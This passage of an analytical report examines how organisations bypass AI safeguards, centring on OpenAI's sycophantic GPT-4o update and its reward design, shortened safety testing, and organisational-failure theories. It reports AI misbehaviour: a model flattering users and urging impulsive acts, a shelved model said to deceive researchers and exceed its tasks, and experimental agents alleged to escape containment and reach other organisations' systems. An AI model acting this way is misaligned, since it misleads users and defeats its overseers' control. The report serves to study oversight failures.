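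The new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI itself said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If someone asked whether to stop taking their medication, it could have encouraged them to stop instead of advising them to call a doctor.

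OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

### How rewards for approval can produce flattery

The cause was probably how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combined several scores, which it calls reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. For the April update it added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

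Suppose the developer uses just two scores, one for quality and one for user approval, and gives approval a weight of *w*:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

A user asks what the model thinks of a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. These invented scores lead to the following totals:

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
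|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 33% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A modest change in the weights can reverse the behaviour that training rewards. Training rewards honesty when approval has a weight of 10%, but it rewards flattery when that weight is above one third, even if quality still has more weight.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

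This also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. The test measured whether people liked the new model, which OpenAI had trained partly on whether people liked its answers. A flattering model should do well on such a test, so it was a poor check for excessive flattery, though it could have caught a version that annoyed users.

### The testers' unease

The automated evaluations looked good as well, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also hadn't told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, but some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

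OpenAI then had to weigh good results from automated tests and a user trial against a vague warning from experts. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the experts.

In fairness to OpenAI, testers' vague unease is weak evidence that an update is harmful, because people who test models all day will often dislike something. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 35 updates that worry them, or 23%, are harmful. In this example, a company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would mostly cancel harmless ones.

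But OpenAI didn't have to cancel the update. It could have waited a week and asked the testers to find out what was bothering them. Waiting makes sense whenever

*p* × (harm prevented by finding the fault) > cost of the delay,

where *p* is the chance that the extra week reveals a real fault. For a personality update that nobody was waiting for, the cost of a week was probably small. The possible harm was much larger, given how many people used ChatGPT for personal advice.

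The lack of a sycophancy test was a gap in OpenAI's safeguards rather than a bypass of them. Setting aside the testers' concerns is closer to an override, although the testers had reported an impression, not a failed test. Expert testing could also become a review in name only if the company always follows the quantitative results when they conflict with the testers' judgement.

### What OpenAI changed

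After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

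The promise to block launches over behaviour was the most important, because it changed what a bad result could do.

A decision in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI now acts on such results at least some of the time. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The launch had been planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

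OpenAI may have found it easier to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Holding back a product is harder for a company that has nothing else to sell. The public also can't see how many models had similar faults that OpenAI judged acceptable.

### Shortened testing

Safety tests that can block a launch also need enough time to find problems. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. Some employees said they had felt pressure to hurry, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that assessed severe risks told the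 newspaper that the tests had met the company's requirements, but that the schedule was not a good way to do the work.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the earlier versions were essentially the same as those it released.

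Automation can reasonably shorten some safety testing. Software can put 10,000 fixed questions to a model overnight, and a company that does this well may learn more in a week than it once did in a month. Expert testing is harder to speed up, because testers have to notice something odd, form a theory about it and try variations. If a fault usually takes two months to find, a team with one week will probably miss it, however good its software is.

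A tester who finds a fault two days before a public event with a fixed launch date also faces pressure to accept a promise to fix it later. Validators at JPMorgan were under similar pressure when they approved a risk model whose owners had promised to fix its spreadsheets later. The press reports, which rely largely on unnamed people, don't establish that OpenAI released a dangerous model because of such pressure.

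OpenAI has not blamed the sycophantic update on a lack of time either. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results, but it might have given the uneasy testers a chance to explain what was wrong.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, appears to have skipped a joint safety review. The two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it.

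Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later said that some Bing results had come from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. According to a 2025 Atlantic article quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, OpenAI's directors felt that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been forthcoming with them about matters including a breach of the safety board's protocols.

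This could be a case of exclusion from scope, if Microsoft's staff thought a small trial did not count as a release, though the people in India who used the search engine still received the model's answers. A joint board is especially easy to bypass this way, because either company can start a trial on its own servers and the other may not find out.

### Finding faults after release

OpenAI has long defended releasing models gradually and improving their safeguards as problems appear, which it calls "iterative deployment". The argument is strongest for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

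1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*.

If each user has one conversation, the results are:

| Stage | Conversations | Expected number with the fault | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Trial with 300,000 users | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Release to 1% of users | 5 million | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| Release to all users | 500 million | 5,000 | Nearly 100% |

Testers who held 10,000 conversations would probably never see this fault. Real users also do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI says it learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its work.

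The same table supports releasing slowly. Moving from 1% of users to everyone adds almost nothing to the chance of finding this fault, but it exposes about 100 times as many people to it. OpenAI took about a day to roll out the April update to all users, and its staff needed two more days to recognise the problem. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% for a week, it might have learned nearly as much with a small fraction of the harm.

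Observing a model helps only if somebody recognises the fault. OpenAI had already observed the sycophantic model in a user trial and taken the users' approval as a good sign. Some harms also take longer than a week to appear, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot that agrees with everything.

The company must also be able to undo the release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't have recalled a model that people had downloaded, or reversed decisions people had already made on the model's advice. For severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, even one failure could be unacceptable.

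### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, argued more broadly against iterative deployment when he resigned. In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

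Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the essay, in which he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices. But he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take enough care. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies build more capable systems.

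OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," the spokesperson told Reuters (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports the claim that it holds back models. But OpenAI itself decides when it needs to slow down, and Robinson argues that a company in a hurry will make that judgement badly.

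Robinson's criticism resembles that of Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, and those who think the process works have little reason to write about it. Robinson's account still deserves weight because he worked on the documents in which OpenAI told the public whether each model was safe.

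Robinson partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with aviation. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but he warns that AI abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make models act as people intend. A regulator could not write an aviation-style safety standard for a behaviour that nobody knows how to measure. Defenders of iterative deployment can take this as a reason to learn from use, but Robinson's view that it is a reason to do the research first becomes more convincing as the possible damage grows.

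### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. The suit followed several incidents in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped the company's control during testing and gained access to other organisations' systems.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development above safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This would be a clear bypass if the state can prove it, but so far the state only alleges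 it "based on information and belief".

Launch decisions can't protect the public from a model that is still being tested, which is when the incidents in the suit happened. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while it trains and tests models. There can be a good reason for this, because evaluators can't find out the worst a model can do unless they test it without the safeguards that make it refuse. But the test environment then has to contain the model, and a company that checks its test environments less thoroughly than it checks models before release leaves the public at risk during testing.

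The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without descriptions of them.

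In an August report, before the suit, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta wants binding court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, though another way of counting might make the total far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it runs tests would probably matter more than a penalty of around $400,000.

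### Anthropic's delay and METR's review

OpenAI's rival Anthropic has tried to slow down before the release stage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

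As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This fills a gap in ordinary launch rules, because a company can start using a powerful model internally long before selling it. Two weeks may be enough for staff to find obvious faults, but some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities reportedly took two months to find.

The delay may not slow AI progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. Six weeks of security work could still be valuable. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic imposed the delay on itself and can presumably end it, for example if a competitor gets ahead.

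Anthropic also let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, review its argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

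METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers of the report could not have discovered this. METR could criticise the company but had no power to stop a release. Its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also become less persuasive as the company's models improve.

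## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. Its last column rates the evidence that a bypass took place, not the evidence of how much harm it did.

| Case | Safeguard | Kind of bypass | Incentive | Who gained | Who bore the harm | Who could have stopped it | Evidence of a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: Meta | Bans based on a fraud score | Override, through a cap on lost revenue; exclusion from scope | Advertising revenue | Meta, agencies, fraudsters | Users | Senior executives | Strong: internal documents, though Meta disputes their meaning |
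| Insurance: UnitedHealth | Doctors' review of decisions to stop paying | Nominal review | Target for length of stay | The insurer | Patients and families | Doctors, naviHealth's managers | Moderate for case managers, weak for doctors |
| Hiring: New York employers | Yearly bias audit | Exclusion from scope | Avoiding audit costs and lawsuits | Employers, software vendors | Rejected applicants | Employers, the city | Weak: nobody knows which employers the law covers |
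| Finance: JPMorgan | Risk limit and model validation | Retuning | Larger trading positions | Traders, briefly | The bank and its shareholders | Validators, senior management | Strong: two detailed investigations |
| Office work | Limits on tools and data | Off-system use | Deadlines, convenience | Employees, often employers too | Employers, people whose data leaked | Managers, security teams | Strong: interviews and several surveys |
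| Software: Amazon | Peer review and limited permissions | Disputed, possibly exclusion from scope | Speed, a target for AI use (link unproven) | Amazon, if work went faster | Customers | Engineering managers | Weak: Amazon disputes much of the reporting |
| Model release: OpenAI | Expert testing | Close to an override | Good user ratings, pace of launches | OpenAI, briefly | ChatGPT users | Whoever approved the launch | Strong on events, weak on motives |

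In most of these cases the bypass harmed outsiders and benefited the organisation whose own staff were best placed to stop it. JPMorgan is the main exception, because the bank itself lost at least $6.2 billion.

Who bears the harm may affect how soon an organisation corrects itself. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and JPMorgan dropped its new risk model after just over three months. In both cases the company could see the damage in its own product or accounts. Scam victims and rejected job applicants are scattered, and many never learn what happened to them. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only seven cases.

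Few of the bypasses clearly broke a rule. The most obvious violations were by office workers who pasted company data into public chatbots. Executives seldom need to break a rule, because they can raise a limit, exempt themselves or set a target that conflicts with the safeguard.

### Deliberate choice

The simplest explanation is that managers knew what a bypass would do and chose it because it paid. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company *G*, and that regulators catch it with probability *q* and fine it *F*. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if

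*G* > *q* × *F*.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model of misconduct and thinks regulators rely on it too much (*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, 1998).

The formula correctly predicts what Meta did in two situations. Its staff expected the legally riskiest scam ads to bring in more than any fine would cost, so the ads would be profitable even if a fine was certain. In Taiwan, where staff expected fines to exceed Meta's profit, the company verified its advertisers. Meta denies that it acts only when regulators force it to.

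The model also fits the New York employers who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. It doesn't fit employers who had never heard of the law, and it fits OpenAI poorly because nothing suggests that anyone there expected the update to flatter users so much. At JPMorgan, an accurate calculation would have favoured keeping the old risk model, though the new one may have looked attractive to traders who were over their limit.

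Vaughan doubts that such calculations are common. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But public bodies don't earn profits, and managers who do weigh fines against revenue have good reason not to write it down. Meta's documents are unusual because they record this weighing. Vaughan mentions an older example from Ford, whose executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a money value for the lives lost in accidents.

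### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan's own explanation comes from her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after one of its booster rockets failed, killing seven astronauts. Using interviews and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, she found that managers had followed the safety rules. The accepted account was that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the launch schedule.

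She traced the problem back almost ten years, through a cycle that NASA's engineers repeated:

1. They found unexpected damage to a booster after a flight and treated it as an increased risk.
2. They analysed the damage, found a local cause and fixed it.
3. They concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the next flights often came back undamaged.
4. When damage appeared again, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

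One of the fixes was a heat-resistant putty to help seal the joints, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each decision looked reasonable at the time, but together they led NASA to tolerate much more. Vaughan calls this the "normalisation of deviance". Senior reviewers didn't notice the trend because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on what the engineers told them.

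The evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying in unusually cold weather but couldn't prove their case. After the disaster, two investigators compared temperature and booster damage across all the earlier flights and found a clear link. The engineers had the data but had never made this comparison.

The use of unapproved chatbots fits this theory best, because the series of apparently harmless leaks at Australian infrastructure operators resembles the shuttle's safe returns. However, many office workers know they are breaking a rule, whereas NASA's engineers thought they were doing their jobs properly.

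OpenAI's launch decision resembles the one made on the evening before the Challenger launch. In both cases, experts had a justified worry that they could not support with numbers. Vaughan argues that NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers before a launch, but that in such unfamiliar conditions the experts' intuition should have been enough to stop one. OpenAI's later promise to block launches on the basis of testers' impressions follows the same principle. But one decision doesn't show normalisation, which would require a series of earlier updates that OpenAI released despite similar unease. No record of such a series is public.

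The more than 330 limit breaches at JPMorgan resemble normalisation only superficially, because a risk manager there dismissed an alarming estimate as "garbage", whereas NASA's engineers investigated each problem before accepting it. Meta's staff had not come to see the scam ads as harmless, since they went on calling them scams and estimating the revenue from them. The theory barely applies to a New York employer that never tests its software, because that employer has no warnings to explain away.

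### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Vaughan explains how people come to misread a danger. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, asks what pushes an organisation towards it. He describes everyday work as moving within three limits. Beyond the first, the work costs too much and the company fails. Beyond the second, the staff can't cope, and beyond the third, there is an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the accident limit. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while the campaigns last.

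His examples include the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in charge of cargo, passengers, schedules and the harbour had each made choices that saved time or money in their own area. None of them could easily see how those choices combined.

Having several safeguards can hide the drift. Imagine a software team with three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of faulty changes. The team produces 50 faulty changes a year.

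| Checks still working | Faulty changes that get through | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | One in 20 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | One in 2 years |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 5 a year |

If staff stop doing one of the checks properly, the risk rises tenfold, but the team will probably have no failure in the following year. They may reasonably conclude that the check was a waste of time. When a second check lapses, failures become frequent, and whoever skipped the second check is likely to be blamed.

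The case managers at naviHealth fit Rasmussen's theory well because they had both heavy caseloads and a strict target for length of stay. The shortened safety tests at OpenAI also look like drift, unless automation made up for the lost time. The theory predicts that reviewers at Amazon spend less time on each change as AI tools produce more code, but Amazon has not published the figures needed to check this.

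Meta fits the pattern of drift less well, because its managers set a limit on how much revenue the enforcement team could cost the company. New York's employers had no established practice of bias audits to drift from.

Almost every organisation is under pressure to cut costs and save effort, so Rasmussen's theory can explain almost any failure afterwards. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the idea is coherent but not that it describes a particular company. A better test would follow one safeguard over time, for example by recording the average minutes per review each month.

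Drift and deliberate choice can also occur at different levels of the same company. NaviHealth's managers deliberately set the 1% target, and their staff may then have drifted towards accepting the algorithm's predictions.

### Formal rules kept apart from daily work

Vaughan and Rasmussen mostly write about organisations that are trying to be safe. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt formal procedures because regulators, customers and the public expect them. A company without them looks careless, even if they would do little good. But following the procedures closely can get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps its daily work separate from them, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and inspections become ceremonial.

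A decoupled organisation avoids finding out whether its procedures work, because the answer could embarrass it. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and schools play down measures of what pupils learn. A useful test for the seven cases is therefore whether each organisation avoided finding out if its AI safeguards worked.

New York's hiring law fits Meyer and Rowan's account well. They say that outside authorities also avoid looking too closely, and the city's enforcement department declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Cigna's batch denials also fit the account well, and the published minutes of UnitedHealthcare's committee record no check for wrongful denials.

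Meta doesn't fit Meyer and Rowan's account, since its staff measured scam advertising in great detail. JPMorgan fits only in part. Its validators approved a model in return for a promise to fix the spreadsheets later, and Meyer and Rowan list promises of reform among the ways organisations cope with procedures that don't match their work. But the risk limit wasn't only for show, because staff needed a model that brought them back under it.

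Decoupling policy from practice can be deliberate or unintended. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were intentional, while others emerged from uncoordinated local decisions.

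An organisation can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving the rule's purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* calls this a gap between means and ends and argues that it is now more common than ignoring the rule. The New York audit that used randomly generated scores is an extreme example, because the employer had an audit to publish but readers learned almost nothing from it.

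### Complexity as the cause

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a rival explanation. He argued that some systems are so complex that accidents are inevitable, however well people manage them. These "normal accidents" happen when small faults combine unexpectedly in a "tightly coupled" system, where trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off cooling water. A relief valve jammed open, and other valves were shut because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a test. The operators' instruments misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining pumps.

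If Perrow is right, stricter compliance would prevent fewer failures than one might expect. Extra safeguards could make failures more likely by adding more parts that can interact.

Perrow's theory explains part of what happened at OpenAI, where several changes that each looked beneficial seem to have together caused the model's flattery. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model after testers had expressed concern. The theory may also apply to Amazon's December outage, because an agent with broad permissions can delete a system before anyone has time to react.

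In the other cases, people had plenty of warning and time to act. Meta's staff estimated how many scam ads users saw each day. JPMorgan's traders exceeded their limits for months. The harm to patients and job applicants came from the same kind of decision repeated thousands of times, not from a rare combination of faults. Complexity may have made some of these bypasses harder to notice, but it did not make them inevitable.

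### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, an organisation also has to explain who was responsible. Rasmussen points out that people rarely follow written procedures to the letter, so investigators can nearly always find somebody near the accident who broke a rule. Elish argues that automation makes this worse by creating a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the technology.

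One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to take over with little warning. They raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. Many American headlines blamed them, but fewer readers learned that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, though not yet on this plane.

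Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blame fell on its software. She suggests several reasons why the operators escaped it:

- The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already found the fault.
- The operators could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, except from patients who felt pain.
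- The machine had clearly failed to work as designed.

A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely after a sudden, public failure in which a human seemed to be in control and the technology appeared to work.

On paper, UnitedHealth makes clinicians responsible for the final decision and for checking a tool's evidence, so a wrong denial can be blamed on the clinician rather than the tool. So far, though, public criticism has focused mainly on the company and its algorithm. Elish's theory helps explain why, because the harm emerged gradually rather than in one dramatic accident. Doctors had the authority to refuse to sign a denial, so a doctor who signed one without reading the file would deserve some of the blame. Case managers had less power, and one says naviHealth fired her partly for missing its targets.

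Amazon's case is a closer match. The company blamed its December outage on user error, not AI, but the engineer using the agent may not have set the permissions. In March, an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice and perhaps should have checked it, but other people were responsible for the outdated wiki behind the advice and for letting the tool rely on it.

Amazon did not publicly name either engineer, and nothing in the public record shows that it punished them. It also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it saw the problem as more than one person's mistake. The evidence is stronger for Elish's account of how a company may describe a failure than for a claim that Amazon's engineers suffered because of one.

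### A study of workplace AI incidents

Some of the responsibility may lie with the people who design AI tools. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examined whether workplace incidents happen because tools differ from what workers want.

They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, and worked in four steps:

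1. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, picked out 286 incidents that happened at work. It then matched 214 of them to specific tasks, such as legal research. Because an incident can involve several tasks, this produced 482 "task occurrences".
2. The researchers asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for each task. They used 12 pairs of opposites, such as fast or explainable, and basic or precise.
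3. For each task occurrence, GPT-5 judged from the news reports whether the system had shown the opposite of what workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened otherwise. This left 378 cases of misalignment, in 179 incidents.
4. The researchers attributed a misalignment to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that workers did not want.

By this method, misalignment contributed to 84% of the workplace incidents, and 74% of the misaligned tasks could be attributed to developers. The most common complaint was that a system was too basic when workers wanted precision.

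The 74% covers disagreements about any of the 12 pairs of traits, although the abstract links it to developers who focused too much on efficiency and speed. Developers did differ most from workers on those traits. The study's counts, 293 of 378, also come to 78%, not 74%.

The coding was fairly careful. Two researchers checked GPT-5's answers on samples of 100 incidents, and its final answers agreed closely with theirs. But for the first two coding tasks, they improved the instructions and then tested them again on the same 100 incidents, so the agreement would probably be lower on new ones.

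The attribution to developers is much weaker. The 197 developers in the survey had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, so a difference between their preferences and those of users is poor evidence that the systems' actual developers were to blame for the failures.

The rule for attributing blame also pushes the figure up, because a disagreement about just one relevant trait is enough. Suppose developers and workers disagree about 40% of traits, independently of one another, and that three traits contributed to an incident. The chance of at least one disagreement is

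1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78%.

These are invented figures, but they show how a high share can arise even when developers and workers agree about most traits.

de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their database favours newsworthy incidents in the United States, and that judging from reports what would have happened otherwise cannot establish causes as an experiment could. They did not measure whether safeguards existed or whether anybody bypassed them. Their study is therefore weak evidence about bypasses in general, though some of its incidents are relevant. In one, an automated system sent out field technicians on the basis of false alarms, and the team responsible could not turn it off. In another, Amazon's software ended delivery drivers' contracts with little human involvement. A developer may have built such a system for speed because an employer asked for it, and the researchers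 themselves say that developers' choices reflect their companies' priorities.

### What seven failures cannot show

These cases are public because something went wrong, somebody leaked documents, or a regulator or researcher investigated. They can't show how common bypasses are. If *N* organisations use a safeguard, a share *b* of them bypass it, and outsiders discover a share *d* of those bypasses, then

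known cases = *N* × *b* × *d*.

Suppose there are seven known cases among 1,000 organisations. We couldn't tell from those cases alone whether 70 organisations bypassed the safeguard and outsiders discovered one in ten of them, or 700 did and outsiders discovered one in a hundred.

The selection also distorts what the cases seem to have in common. All the named companies are large, but that may be because journalists, senators and prosecutors pay more attention to large companies. Sales goals and deadlines appear throughout, but they are also common in organisations whose safeguards work. Finding out whether they cause bypasses requires comparing these cases with organisations that had similar incentives but no bypass. CVS is one small comparison, since it also used AI to cut spending on nursing facilities but without a steep rise in denials.

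Hindsight also makes JPMorgan's 330 breaches look like an obvious warning, because the bank went on to lose billions. Nobody has published how often other trading desks breached their limits that year without serious losses. If such breaches were routine, JPMorgan's were a weaker warning than they now seem.

Some studies largely avoid this bias. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed workers without knowing whether they had broken any rules. Berg and colleagues' data included loan applications that officers handled honestly, and Gong and colleagues could compare branches with different targets for AI use. These studies give better estimates of how common a practice is or what causes it, but each covers only one kind of behaviour or one company.

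### Bypasses that do more good than harm

Some of these bypasses may have been worth it. An engineer who uses a public chatbot to summarise a harmless document might finish two hours earlier and put nobody at risk. A nursing-home patient who goes home sooner might recover just as well. A more accurate risk model at JPMorgan would have been an improvement even if traders had wanted it for selfish reasons.

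Theories of organisational failure allow for reasonable departures from procedure. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can strike simply by following every rule, and that operators' departures often make sense given their workload. Meyer and Rowan think informal arrangements may be the most reasonable way to get work done when the official procedure doesn't suit the work.

Comparing results can show whether a practice did harm. Berg and colleagues did this for repeated scoring attempts at one bank and found extra defaults, which suggests that the practice did harm there on average. Most of the other cases lack such a comparison. UnitedHealth, for example, could compare the recovery of patients who left on the predicted day with that of similar patients who stayed longer.

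A bypass can have a net benefit and still be unfair. If it saves a company $10 million and costs its customers $6 million, the net gain is $4 million, but the customers didn't agree to pay for it. Office workers who use chatbots often share some of the risk with their employer, whereas Meta's users saw more scams and got nothing in return. Even a useful bypass does less good when it is kept secret, because the people who maintain the safeguard never learn that it is too strict, and everyone who follows the rule is still held back by it.

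## Changing incentives and accountability

Most of the seven cases involve a sales goal, a deadline or a staff target. An obvious remedy is to change what people gain from bypassing a safeguard, or how accountable they are for doing so. The best evidence on such changes comes from banking and predates today's AI.

### Paying for output and care

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others. One of their examples is paying teachers based on students' test scores, which may improve basic skills but draw effort away from creative thinking. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

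A small example shows how this works. A loan officer spends *x* hours on output (processing applications) and *z* hours on care (checking the software's recommendations). The bank pays her *a* for each hour of output and *b* for each hour of care. Each extra hour is more tiring than the one before, which the example represents as a cost of (*x* + *z*)²/2. She chooses her hours to maximise

*a* × *x* + *b* × *z* − (*x* + *z*)²/2.

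Her cost depends only on her total hours, so moving an hour from care to output changes her pay by *a* − *b* and leaves her cost the same. If *a* is larger than *b*, she moves every hour to output. Another hour pays *a*, and its cost equals the hours she has already worked, so she stops when *x* = *a*.

| Pay for output (*a*) | Pay for care (*b*) | Hours of output | Hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|
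| 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
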